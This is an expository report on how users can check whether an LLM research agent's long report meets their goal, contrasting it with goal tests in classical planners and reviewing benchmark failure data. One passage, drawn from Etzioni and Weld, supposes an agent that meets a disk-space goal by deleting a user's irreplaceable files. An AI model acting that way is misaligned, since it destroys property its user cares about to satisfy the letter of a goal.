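# Verifying that an LLM agent has achieved its goal when the output is a long report

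## What a research agent does and what its user has to check

A research agent is a language model that works in a loop, searching for information, opening sources and writing a report until it decides to stop. Several companies sell one under the name "deep research". The user types a broad question, leaves, and comes back to a long report with citations. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) describes one intended use of Google's larger agent, a nightly job that prepares due-diligence reports for a team of analysts by morning.

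The user then has to decide whether the document does what they asked for. The answer to a short factual question is easy enough to check by looking it up. A long report needs several separate checks, and the user can do only some of them using the report alone.

### The loop

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the loop to three tools: search, fetch and stop.

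1. The agent starts from the user's request, *q*. Every later action and its result join the request in a growing history, and the model reads that history before each new step.
2. If the model chooses to search, it writes a query, and a search engine returns the top few results. Each result consists of a title, an address and a snippet of text.
3. If the model chooses to fetch, it names an address and receives the text of that page.
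4. What the agent has gathered forms an evidence pool, *D*. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, often dozens of times.
5. At some point the model chooses to stop.
6. The model writes the report, *r*, from the request and the pool: *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*).

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) lists more actions, adding planning, analysis and synthesis to searching and reading. It distinguishes external evidence from material the model produces itself, such as a plan or an interim analysis. Both are added to the same running state, so a mistaken note from early in the run can affect the report much as a fetched page does.

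Commercial agents add steps to the loop but keep its basic structure. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which a lead model writes a plan and gives parts of the question to other models, which search in parallel. The lead model reads their results and decides whether to request more research. When the research is finished, another model reads the report and the documents and decides where to place the citations. A citation in such a report is therefore a source that a model matched to the sentence after it was written, which may not be the source the sentence came from.

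According to the documentation for Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a typical task takes about 80 search queries and costs one to three dollars. Most tasks finish within 20 minutes. The larger version may run up to about 160 queries.

A research agent can lose material at every step, and the finished report may not show the loss. A search returns only the top-ranked results, and testers of early versions of Anthropic's agent noticed that it consistently chose pages optimised for search engines over academic PDFs that ranked lower. Fetching a page can also fail. Yu and colleagues logged 4,666 steps that MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model, took on 100 difficult web-search questions. In 392 of those steps (about 8%), a website's bot defences blocked the agent. Some agents don't fetch pages at all and work only from the snippets in the search results.

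Nothing in the loop also ensures that the agent stops only when its research is complete. The lead model in Anthropic's system stops when it judges that it has enough. In *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026), the agent's instructions allow six rounds of research unless the user names another number, and Google sets a limit of 60 minutes. Models also differ widely in when they give up. Yu and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, to sort the failures of two models on the same questions. On one set of 100 questions, the judge classified 75 runs of GPT-5-mini and one run of MiroThinker-30B as stopping too early. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and I would not expect its rate to hold for the agents now on sale.

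 The contrast matters more than the rate: with identical questions and tools, one model kept looking where the other quit.

Products differ in what they give the user at the end. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* lists a report with a table of contents, a section of sources used, and a history of how the research progressed. Such a history is an activity log, a record of the queries an agent ran and the sources it opened. It is useful, but it covers how the agent gathered material better than how it wrote the report. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task twice, changed one fact about the user, and compared the two runs. On a scale where 1 means that the runs differ fully in the expected direction, the search requests scored 0.15 and the final recommendations 0.83. The two scores are not calibrated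 against each other, so the size of the gap means little. Still, two runs can search similarly and recommend different things, and a list of queries would not show that difference.

### "Was the goal achieved?"

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, includes verifying that an agent has achieved its goal among twelve difficulties in communication between people and agents. Its example is an agent that follows a complex plan to survey a literature and eventually produces a 100-page report. Bansal and colleagues argue that confirming the report meets the user's intent would take considerable effort, and that software may not be able to do it instead because the report may contain invented facts and references. The agent also sees only part of the world, and nobody can easily specify in advance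 what counts as a successful result, which classical planning programs require.

They add a case that is harder to check than an invented reference. Suppose the survey includes nothing by a particular author. The user has to find out whether the agent checked every place where that author might have published. A reader can look up an invented reference and fail to find it, but a missing author leaves nothing to look up. The author may have written nothing relevant, or the agent may never have searched the right journal, or it may have opened the paper and dropped it while writing. The 100 pages could read the same in all three cases.

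Bansal and colleagues argue from experience and report a small trial, but they don't measure error rates. They asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for recent papers that cite an earlier paper. Copilot returned links to the earlier paper itself. ChatGPT returned two papers, although a few hundred cite the earlier one. Those systems are long out of date, but a user who doesn't know roughly how many papers to expect could easily miss a failure like ChatGPT's.

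### An invented example

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A school authority asks a research agent for a survey of research on whether phone bans raise attainment. It receives 60 pages with 120 references and 200 claims, where a claim is a single checkable statement. One claim is that "no randomised trial has been done in secondary schools". Such a trial would assign pupils, classes or schools to a ban at random, so that any differences between the groups at the start would be due to chance.

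The authority may rely heavily on that sentence, for instance when deciding whether to pay for a trial of its own. Checking it takes care, because a hurried reader could mistake either of two real studies for a refutation. The University of Copenhagen's *Phone-free lessons boost marks, major experiment shows* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 16,683 students in India, in which some groups put their phones in a box at the start of class and their average marks rose by 0.073 standard deviations. Those students attended higher education institutions, so the trial does not contradict the sentence. The other is a large American study of schools that lock phones in pouches. According to Stanford University, its researchers compared schools that had adopted the pouches with others that had not. The policy was therefore not assigned at random, so this study does not contradict the sentence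 either.

The authority faces six questions about its 60 pages:

1. **Does the report answer the request?** The authority asked about attainment, and 60 pages on pupils' sleep would not help it.
2. **Are the claims true?** The share of a report's claims that are true is its factual precision.
3. **Do the sources exist?** A citation to a source that never existed is a hallucinated reference.
4. **Do the sources support the text?** Citation support means that the cited source says what the sentence citing it says.
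5. **What is missing?** Coverage is the share of what a complete report should contain that the report does contain.
6. **Was the search thorough?** Search adequacy means that the agent looked hard enough to justify stopping, and to justify saying that something does not exist.

Developers often make fewer distinctions. Yu and colleagues want a report to be grounded in the evidence pool, consistent across sources, and complete with respect to the request. They write grounding as *G*(*r*, *D*), a function of only the report *r* and the pool *D*. If a trial exists but the agent never fetched it, the sentence about randomised trials can therefore be well grounded in *D* and still be false. Anthropic's grading scheme has the same gap, because its "factual accuracy" criterion is whether claims match their sources.

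The sentence about trials shows how much the six answers can differ. It may be true even though the review it cites does not exist. The review may exist but cover only primary schools, so that it does not support the sentence. Or the review may support the sentence word for word but date from 2019, and a trial run in 2023 has since made the sentence false. The false sentence would still answer the request as directly as a true one. If the authority runs only primary schools, the sentence can be true and properly cited but of no use to the authority.

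A survey can also have full coverage without an adequate search, or the reverse. An agent that ran only three queries, all in English, might by luck find every study there is, but those queries would not justify saying that no trial exists. Another agent might search thoroughly in four languages and open the page of a trial in secondary schools, then lose track of it while writing and so omit the study that the authority most needed.

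Measured failures divide in a similar way. Yu and colleagues had their LLM judge examine 100 runs from each of two research agents. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, strayed from the user's instructions in 51 runs, and in 30 of those the judge found no other fault. Step Deep Research strayed in only 7 runs, but in 80 it wrote content that its retrieved sources did not support, and in 60 of those the judge found no other fault. Checking only for unsupported content would have passed the 30 Open Deep Research runs, and checking only whether the agent followed instructions would have passed the 60 Step Deep Research runs. Correct answers did not always come from thorough searches either. On the question set where GPT-5-mini so often stopped early, it answered 41 of 100 questions correctly, but the judge found only 19 runs free of error, so at least 22 correct answers came from runs that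 the judge had faulted.

### Precision and recall

Questions 2 and 5 correspond to the standard ratios precision and recall. Precision is the share of what a system returned that is right, and recall is the share of what it should have returned that it did.

Suppose ten studies belong in the authority's survey and the agent lists eight. Six of the eight belong there, one is about laptops, and one does not exist. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%.

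An agent can easily raise either figure by letting the other fall. If it lists only one of the ten studies, its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%. If it lists 400 papers on phones and schools, including all ten, its recall is 100% and its precision is 2.5%.

Factual precision applies the first ratio to claims. If 190 of the 200 claims are true, factual precision is 95%, but that figure doesn't show which ten are false. It also gives every claim the same weight, so the sentence about randomised trials counts for one two-hundredth of the score even if the authority's whole decision depends on it.

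Coverage is a form of recall, and it is difficult to check for a different reason. To calculate precision, the reader divides by the number of items in the report, such as the eight studies or the 200 claims. Checking those items may be slow (the 120 references alone would take 20 hours at ten minutes each), but the reader can count them and test a sample. To calculate recall, the reader has to divide by the number of studies that belong in the survey, which the report doesn't contain. The example assumes that this number is ten, but a real school authority wouldn't know it, which is partly why it asked for a survey.

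## How classical planners test whether a goal is reached

A classical planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. Someone must first write the goal in a formal language. This takes work, but it allows a short program to check whether the final situation meets the goal.

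The check is harder when the planner cannot observe everything, and harder still when the goal contains the word "all". Planning researchers were working on incomplete information by 1976, and they continued to use formal goals.

### States, actions and goals

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planner for a robot that moves around and pushes boxes. The planner uses states, actions and a goal condition, and later planning languages kept all three.

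A state is a set of statements that describe the world at one moment, such as where the robot and each box are. An action has a precondition, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and two lists of effects. The add list contains the statements that the action makes true, and the delete list contains those that may no longer be true afterwards. Any statement on neither list stays as it was.

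A goal condition is a formal statement that is true in exactly the states that count as success. Nilsson and Fikes write "push a box to place *b*" as

∃*u* (BOX(*u*) ∧ AT(*u*, *b*))

which means that some object *u* is a box and is at *b*. Any box will do. The goal test is the check of whether the goal condition holds in a given state. STRIPS relied on a theorem prover for this and limited how long it could try, so a failed proof did not show that the goal was false. The test is much simpler if the state and the goal are both plain lists of facts.

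Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, give a small delivery problem of this kind. Their manual defines the Planning Domain Definition Language, a common notation that they wrote for a planning competition. In the example, somebody has a briefcase, a dictionary and a paycheck at home, and the paycheck is in the briefcase. They want the briefcase and the dictionary at the office, and the paycheck at home. The goal is a set of three facts:

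*G* = { at(briefcase, office), at(dictionary, office), at(paycheck, home) }

There are three kinds of action. Taking an object out of the briefcase is always allowed. Putting an object in works only if the object and the briefcase are in the same place. Moving the briefcase also moves everything inside it. The following plan has three steps:

| Step | Facts that are true afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | at(briefcase, home), at(dictionary, home), at(paycheck, home), in(paycheck) |
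| 1. Take out the paycheck | at(briefcase, home), at(dictionary, home), at(paycheck, home) |
| 2. Put in the dictionary | at(briefcase, home), at(dictionary, home), at(paycheck, home), in(dictionary) |
| 3. Move the briefcase to the office | at(briefcase, office), at(dictionary, office), at(paycheck, home), in(dictionary) |

The goal test is now a subset check. The plan has reached the goal if *G* ⊆ *s*, where *s* is the final state. A program looks up each of the three goal facts in the last row, finds them all, and returns "yes". The fourth fact, that the dictionary is in the briefcase, does not affect the result because it is not part of *G*.

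The same lookup catches mistakes. If the plan omits step 1, the paycheck travels to the office and at(paycheck, home) is missing from the final state. If it swaps steps 2 and 3, the briefcase has already left when the owner tries to put the dictionary in. PDDL allows that action but gives it no effect, so the plan runs without an error but leaves the dictionary at home.

Goals can also contain "not", "or" and "for all". Suppose the goal also required that the paycheck is *not* in the briefcase. The final state doesn't mention whether it is. PDDL treats any fact missing from the initial description as false, unless the problem specifies otherwise. This is the closed-world assumption, under which anything not recorded as true is false. It works in the briefcase problem because its author invented the world and listed everything in it.

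### Plan validators

A plan validator is a program that takes a problem and a finished plan, simulates the plan, and reports whether it works. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, the validator that checked several thousand plans at the third International Planning Competition. A plan is valid if each action's precondition holds when the action is due to run and the final state satisfies the goal. VAL does not depend on how the plan was produced, so it works equally well on plans that people write by hand, and it suggests repairs when one of those fails.

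Validators also have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found incorrect plans that VAL accepted and correct ones that made it crash. They wrote their own definition of a valid plan in about 50 lines of formal logic, compared with 224 lines of code for the same job in VAL. They then used a theorem prover to prove that their validator follows the definition. A person still has to read those 50 lines and judge whether the definition is right, but that is much less work than reading a whole program.

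No validator can show that the goal was the right one. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives the example of a request to reduce disk use below 90%. An agent could pass the goal test by deleting irreplaceable files without a backup, which would infuriate a user who cared about the files but left them out of the goal. Some goals cannot be expressed in any planning language, and Howey and colleagues mention ones that are political, ambiguous or liable to change. For such goals, VAL can still check that a plan is executable, but a person has to judge whether it achieves what they wanted.

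### When the planner cannot see everything

The briefcase planner starts with a complete and correct list of facts. A warehouse robot or a program that searches the internet rarely has one, so it has to keep track of what it does not know.

A belief state is the set of world states that the agent considers possible given what it has observed. *PSIPLAN* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2000) defines it as all complete states in which everything the agent knows is true. Each unknown yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so 20 unknown facts allow up to about a million.

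With a belief state *W*, the goal test is stricter because the agent can conclude that it has reached the goal only if *G* ⊆ *w* for every state *w* in *W*. If the goal holds in only some of those states, the agent cannot tell whether it has succeeded.

Suppose the owner of the briefcase has forgotten whether the paycheck is inside. *W* then contains two states, one with in(paycheck) and one without. A plan that skips step 1 reaches the goal only in the state where the paycheck is already out. The three-step plan succeeds in both, since trying to take out a paycheck that isn't there does no harm. Step 1 makes the two states identical, which removes the uncertainty without anyone looking inside.

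Kakas, Miller and Toni, in *Planning with Incomplete Information*, call a plan weak if it reaches the goal in at least one possible case, and safe if it does so in all of them. A plan can be safe without any sensing. In their vaccination example, injection A protects people with blood type O and injection B protects everyone else, so giving both protects a patient whose blood type is unknown.

A sensing action, such as reading a label or listing a folder, gives the agent information that its plan can branch on. If a blood test were available in the vaccination example, the plan could be to run the test, then give A if the result is type O and B if it is not. The patient would need only one injection, but the plan is safe only if each branch ends in a state that satisfies the goal.

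Some planners prepare a branch for every possible observation. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, trace this approach back to Warren's work in 1976 and object that planning time grows exponentially. Their own planner, XII, alternates between planning and acting. It plans as far as it can, performs a sensing action, and uses the result to continue planning. De Giacomo and Levesque, in *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning*, show why this can help. If a program gets the right information at the right time, it can use simple reasoning that is otherwise correct only for complete knowledge.

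Even with sensing, a planner cannot always find a plan that is guaranteed to work. Golden and colleagues use the old story of a prisoner who must open one of two doors, with a lady behind one and a tiger behind the other. In each of the two possible states, opening the correct door reaches the goal. But the prisoner can find out what is behind a door only by opening it and has only one try, so no plan passes the test in both states.

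### Goals of knowing something

Some requests are for information and don't require any change in the world. The goal is then a condition on the whole belief state *W*. An agent knows whether *p* is true if *p* is true in every state in *W* or false in every state in *W*. If *p* is true in some states and false in others, the agent has more to find out.

Babaian and Schmolze, in *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, give a warehouse robot the goal of identifying every container of fragile goods that will go to Boston. The robot knows that B holds fragile goods, that C might, and that no other container does. It also knows that C is going to Chicago, which rules C out whatever it holds. The robot therefore only needs to find out where B is going, which it can do by reading one label, without opening C or looking at any other container.

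A knowledge goal needs careful wording. Suppose a robot's owner asks it to find out whether the paycheck is in the briefcase. The robot could take the paycheck out and then know for certain that the answer is "no". That would satisfy a goal about the present state, but the owner was asking about the state before the robot touched anything. XII's action descriptions therefore separate effects on the world from effects on the agent's information. Some actions have both. Golden and colleagues point out that deleting every file in a folder gives the agent complete information about its contents.

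### Knowing that the list is complete

The word "all" causes the most trouble. Take the goal of printing all the files in a folder named /papers. A classical planner replaces it with one goal for each file it has on record. If the record contains a.dvi and b.dvi, the goal becomes

printed(a.dvi) ∧ printed(b.dvi)

This is equivalent to the original goal only if those are the only files in the folder. Suppose the folder also contains c.dvi, which the planner has no record of. The planner wrongly concludes that the folder holds only two files, because the closed-world assumption treats anything unrecorded as false. It prints those two, looks up the two facts, finds both and reports success, although c.dvi is still unprinted.

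Sometimes the agent can avoid the problem. Golden and colleagues note that a single Unix command, `chmod g+r *`, makes every file in a folder readable to a group of users. The agent can run it without knowing which files are there, or whether there are any, but it needs a list of the files to print each one.

Such gaps are normal on the internet. Etzioni and Weld built a "softbot" (software robot), an agent that used Unix commands and early internet services on a person's behalf. One of their sample requests is to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University. Users filled in a form, and the softbot translated it into a logical goal: every file that is a memo, has "budget" as its subject and does not contain the word "draft" must reach Mitchell.

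Before sending anything, the softbot must work out which Mitchell the user means. If its records contain only one Mitchell at CMU, the closed-world assumption would imply that there are no others, and the memos might go to the wrong person. The softbot instead runs `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, which returns all the Mitchells there. If there are several, it asks the user to choose. It also records that its list of Mitchells at CMU is complete, so it doesn't need to query the university's computer again.

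That last record is a local closed-world statement, which means that the agent knows every case of one specified kind, though its other knowledge may be incomplete. Golden and colleagues define it in terms of the agent's database of facts. For a pattern Φ, such as "file *f* is in the folder /tex", LCW(Φ) means that every instance of Φ that is true in the world is also in the database.

The Unix command `ls -a` returns all the files in a folder, including hidden ones. If an agent runs it in /tex and sees paper.tex and proofs.tex, it stores those two facts, along with the statement that it knows every file in /tex. It could not store a separate fact for each file that isn't there, because there are infinitely many possible file names.

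When the agent later needs to know whether some fact is true, it goes through three steps:

1. If the fact is in the database, the agent uses the recorded value, true or false.
2. If the fact is absent and a local closed-world statement covers it, the fact is false.
3. If the fact is absent and no such statement covers it, its value is unknown.

So the agent can conclude that notes.tex is not in /tex. It won't know whether notes.tex is in /papers until it lists that folder too.

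These statements also give the agent a reason to stop looking. Golden and colleagues imagine a softbot searching for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. It contacts the airline and finds none. If it cannot represent that the airline's list of its own flights is complete, it will go on to contact every travel agent in every directory, some more than once.

They measured the effect on real file searches in Unix. In one set of 22 problems, 13 were solvable and nine were not. The softbot executed 55 steps in total with local closed-world statements, while without them it executed 724 and ran out of time on eight problems. In another set of 14 solvable problems, it executed 55 steps with the statements and 140 without. The saving was much larger in the set with impossible goals, which fits their observation that the softbot otherwise kept searching for something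 that did not exist. The tasks were simple and few, so the exact ratios matter less than this difference.

### How a complete list goes out of date

A local closed-world statement can become false after the agent stores it. Golden and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the agent's own actions cause this. Suppose the agent has run `ls -la` in /papers and knows the length of every file there. The statement that it knows all the lengths becomes false if the agent compresses one of the files, because it no longer knows that file's length, or if it moves in a new file whose length it has never checked. Moving a file out leaves the statement true, because the agent still knows the lengths of the files that remain.

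XII checks for such conflicts while it plans. It can postpone the compression until after the step that needs the lengths. If a new file is coming in, it can add a step to measure that file. It can do this because it has a description of each action and can determine which statements the action would invalidate.

Events outside the agent are more dangerous. If a colleague saves draft.tex in /tex just after the agent has listed the folder, the agent's database still marks its list as complete. A lookup for draft.tex then wrongly returns "false", and nothing in the database reveals the error. XII avoids this problem by assuming that there are no hidden outside events and that the world changes more slowly than the planner plans and acts. In practice, the softbot also gave its beliefs expiry times and had a way to recover from errors. An expiry time limits how long a mistake can last, but a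 belief can still become false before it expires.

Golden, Weld and Etzioni worked out the theory behind these statements in *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates* (1994) and returned to it in a 1997 journal article, *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning*. Other researchers also wanted something between a fully closed and a fully open world. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* lists several versions of the idea, starting with one by Motro in 1989.

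### Lists with known gaps

Statements of complete knowledge in XII cannot have exceptions. Suppose the agent knows every fragile item in box B, and then moves a cup into the box without knowing whether the cup is fragile. "I know every fragile item in box B" is no longer true, so the agent has to discard it. The agent then can no longer rule out other unknown fragile items in the box, even though it added only the cup.

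Babaian and Schmolze fix this by allowing exceptions. Their planner can store a statement such as "no box contains fragile goods, except the box marked FragileStuff". If Box10 arrives with unknown contents, the planner adds it to the exceptions and keeps the rest of the statement. The robot may lift a box only if nothing in it is fragile, so it can still lift Box5, which is not among the exceptions. The planner never has to list all the boxes in the warehouse or check each possible world.

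Unlike reasoning with the earlier statements, PSIPLAN's method also draws every conclusion that follows from what the agent knows, and it remains fast if the statements are not too complicated. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, by Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, presents another method that is both complete and tractable. But better inference does not make the starting facts more reliable. PSIPLAN still assumes that what the agent knows is correct and that only the agent's own actions change the world.

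A tool named Writer's Aid used Babaian and Schmolze's planner to find and download bibliographic records and papers while an author worked on a manuscript. It searched the author's preferred local and internet sources. The planner had a formal goal to compare its knowledge with, so it could identify exactly which information was still missing and avoid repeating searches. The school authority that wants a survey of phone bans supplies no formal goal, only a sentence in English.

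## Why that test does not carry over to a report

The school authority might hope for a goal test for its 60 pages, a program that takes the request and the report and returns a verdict. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this would be easy. Their reasons, with one addition, form an argument with four premises:

1. A goal test needs a condition that somebody fixed in advance, and a request in ordinary language does not supply one.
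2. The test needs access to the relevant state. For a survey, that state is the world's literature on the subject, and the agent and the user each see only part of it.
3. A report describes the world and does not change it. Anyone can confirm that the report exists, but its existence shows nothing about whether it is adequate.
4. Checking a report can cost nearly as much as writing it.

If all four premises hold, the authority can only estimate whether the report succeeded, whereas a planner can determine success by checking a list of facts. Each premise faces a serious objection, and the one about cost needs the most revision.

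### A condition fixed in advance

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six features that people expect of a well-structured problem. One is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The briefcase problem has both, but an architect designing an original house starts with neither and finds some of the relevant information only late in the work.

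The authority's request is more like the house. It leaves open which ages count, whether attainment means exam results or teachers' marks, and whether a ban that applies during lessons counts as a ban. Each choice changes which studies belong in the survey, so two competent researchers could produce different surveys without either making a mistake.

The authority could specify that it wants secondary schools only, exam results only and studies since 2010. Simon's paper partly supports this reply, since its main thesis is that no real boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. Problems acquire structure while people prepare them for a solver.

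Detail in the prompt does help the agent. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared the work of models and people on realistic tasks set by professionals in 44 occupations. One experiment cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse.

Even a detailed request is not a goal condition. GDPval's full prompts are precise, and experts from the right occupation had the request in front of them when they ranked the results, yet they agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Some of that disagreement may be due to carelessness, but a subset check on a list of facts would have produced no disagreement at all.

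Simon's discussion of chess suggests why a survey can do well on a rubric, a list of weighted requirements, without being much use. The best chess move is well defined in principle, but finding it takes far too much computation, so a program instead looks for the move with the highest approximate score, which can still lose the game. A rubric is likewise an approximate score for a survey.

### The request as written and what the user wanted

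A report can fail to meet the requirements the user listed. It can also meet all of them and still not give the user what they need, because the list contains only what the user thought to include.

The small trial by Bansal and colleagues, who asked for recent papers citing an earlier one, produced one of each. Copilot's answer, the earlier paper itself, fails the request as written. ChatGPT's two papers are harder to fault. If both were recent and cited the earlier one, they met the wording, which set no minimum. With *p* for the earlier paper, the wording asks for little more than

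∃*x* (recent(*x*) ∧ cites(*x*, *p*) ∧ listed(*x*))

whereas a researcher who types it probably wants something closer to

∀*x* (recent(*x*) ∧ cites(*x*, *p*) → listed(*x*))

The same English sentence can express either. A few hundred papers cite *p*, so two papers fall far short of the formula with "all".

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the user refine the goal in dialogue, for example by specifying whether self-citations count and the minimum number of papers to fetch. That would have ruled out ChatGPT's answer, but an agent could still meet a minimum of 50 with 50 papers that mention *p* only in passing.

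The agent can ask questions too. If someone wants the top papers by "Peter Clark", it could ask which Peter Clark, or pick the one the user has cited before. The softbot did much the same with its Mitchells, but it had a complete list of them to offer. No command lists the possible meanings of "attainment", and an agent that asked about every vague word would soon tire its user.

Sometimes the user has no answer to give. A comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on whether people can safely delegate work to AI, describes a customer who orders an app. The customer gives vague criteria, discusses the design with the programmer and realises that it is not what they want, but may still not know how to ask for the right thing. Similarly, the authority might realise on page 40 that it mostly needed to know what enforcing a ban costs. Even a careful reading of its request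 would not have revealed this, because the authority had not yet thought of it.

A report can also break the request as written and still be useful. Suppose the authority asks for studies since 2010 and the agent includes a randomised trial from 2008 because it found no other. The authority would be glad to have it. An LLM judge that sees only the request and the report can catch an error like Copilot's, but it can only guess whether the authority would welcome the old trial.

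### Access to the relevant state

Planners with sensing, such as XII, already handle partial observability. A research agent also senses when it opens a paper and obtains its text. If an incomplete view of the world did not stop the softbot, it is fair to ask why it should stop an agent with a far better command of English.

Listing a folder shows the agent everything in it, but a web search doesn't show it everything published on a topic. Even a database that lists all its records will lack some published research. The agent therefore never gets the local closed-world statement it needs, which is that it knows every trial of phone bans in secondary schools.

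The planners' strict test requires the goal to hold in every state in the belief state *W*. If a report claims that "no randomised trial has been done in secondary schools", *W* will always include some states in which such a trial was published in a journal that no search engine covers. The test therefore returns "unknown" whether the agent has run three queries or three thousand, even though the longer search makes the claim more probable.

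A planner also treats what it senses as fact. If the robot reads "Chicago" on a label, its planner records that the container is going to Chicago. But an agent that reads about a gain in marks has learned only that somebody reported a gain. The discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* includes a similar case from medicine. Someone reading a medical paper can look for signs that the data were invented, or that the analysts tried many tests and reported the one that worked, but one paper rarely contains enough to settle whether its result is correct.

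The user has less information than the agent, only the report and perhaps an activity log. Simon's list of features of a well-structured problem also includes the solver being able to get the information it needs with a practicable amount of search.

### A report leaves the world as it was

The briefcase's owner has what they wanted once it reaches the office. Delivery of the agent's survey shows only that a file exists, so 60 blank pages would satisfy a planner's goal of written(report).

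That check has a little value, since graders for Patwardhan and colleagues found that the 2025 Gemini and Grok models often failed to supply a promised file. Everything else the authority cares about concerns how the text relates to the world, and writing the text does not change that world.

Some planning goals can be achieved without changing the world, such as the warehouse robot's goal of identifying the containers for Boston. The test for that goal examined the robot's belief state, which the planner treated as correct. A report contains only English sentences, and their correctness still has to be checked.

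A more practical objection is that people accept commissioned reports every day. An authority that hired consultants would read the summary, ask some questions and pay. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives a pessimistic account of such trust, arguing that most goods in an ordinary house are worse than they need to be in ways the buyer never notices, so their makers have little reason to improve them. One commenter replied that people gain enormously by deferring to others, and that a buyer with little time is right to settle for a good product instead of the best one.

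The commenter's point shows that the authority can act sensibly without certainty, but not that it has verified anything. People accept a consultant's report partly because of the consultant's record and partly because of the work behind it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that this work used to act as a rough filter for scientific papers. A plausible paper took expertise and time, so few people produced one carelessly. AI has made plausible papers easy to produce without making them much easier to check. If the same holds for commissioned reports, 60 competent-looking pages used to be weak evidence of quality and are now even weaker evidence.

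A good track record could replace the lost filter, but building one takes many audits. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the standard calculation. To be 95% confident that at most a share *q* of an agent's drafts are defective, somebody has to audit about 3/*q* drafts of the same kind and find no defects. For a defect rate of 1%, that means about 300 drafts.

### Checking compared with producing

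Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this the asymmetry of verification. Solving a sudoku takes many attempts, while checking a completed grid is trivial. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to the distinctions between recognising and recalling in psychology and between finding and checking a solution in computer science.

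Some web research shows the same asymmetry. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) counted the tool calls that agents made on BrowseComp, a set of questions with short answers that are hard to find. In one question, the agent must identify a 1992 video game from clues, including that the fifth game in its series was the first with a Chinese dub. The model GLM-4.5 needed about 75 tool calls to find an answer and 18 to check one. The gap is smaller on easier questions. On the GAIA benchmark, the model K2 used 6.2 calls to find an answer and 5.8 to check it.

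A sudoku or a BrowseComp question comes with the conditions its answer must meet, and the answer is short. A mathematical proof is longer, but each step should follow from earlier ones, and a program can check the proof if the author writes it in a formal language. Proofs in ordinary prose need a referee. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes verification as the bottleneck even in mathematics, because AI now generates papers faster than people can referee them.

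Wei also gives cases with little or no asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly states that BrowseComp's method of checking short answers does not transfer to long reports with many claims.

A survey contains parts of both sorts:

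| Part of the survey | How to check it | Effort compared with producing it |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation | Search the source for the words | Much less |
| A sum or percentage | Redo the arithmetic | The same, but small |
| "A trial in India found higher marks" | Open the trial | Less |
| "No randomised trial has been done in secondary schools" | Repeat the search, preferably in more places | The same or more |
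| "On balance, the evidence favours a ban" | Read the studies and weigh them again | Nearly the same |

The rows about trials differ in their logic. One example proves "There is a trial" (∃*x*). One example also refutes "There is no trial" (∀*x*), but no single document proves it. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report on a team of AI agents, relies on refutation. Its verifiers receive one claim at a time with the supporting evidence, because falsifying a stated claim takes less open-ended work than writing the report. This makes them good fact checkers, but nobody can give them a study that the writer left out.

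A balanced judgement also takes a lot of effort because prose, as Ma describes, flattens an argument into a reading order. The reader has to work out again which evidence supports which claim, and whether a limitation admitted in one paragraph still applies to a conclusion many pages later. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) goes further, claiming that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, since the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's logic. It gives no measurement, and the difference in effort surely depends on the script.

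In the available measurements, checking work takes much less time than producing it by hand. In GDPval, professionals reported taking an average of 404 minutes to produce a piece of work, and graders took 109 minutes to review one, or 27% as long. Lijo calculates from this that if someone reviews every output, even a model that never needs correcting speeds up the work by at most 3.6 times. The graders spent those 109 minutes deciding which finished piece of work they preferred, which is less thorough than checking every claim.

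*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) gives a rough time per claim. Its 22 participants used AI tools to check a data-driven article, and on average gave 6.0 verdicts in a 24.3-minute session. At about four minutes each, the authority's 200 claims would take 13 and a half hours. Some would still be unresolved, because participants marked 11% of their verdicts "unverifiable".

So whether checking is faster than writing depends on who writes the report. Thirteen hours is about 40 times as long as a typical run of Google's agent, but a person would need weeks to write the survey. Checking the claims in the report takes far longer than the agent took to write it, but far less time than a human author would need. Checking for omissions can take almost as long as a human author would need, because the checker has to repeat the search.

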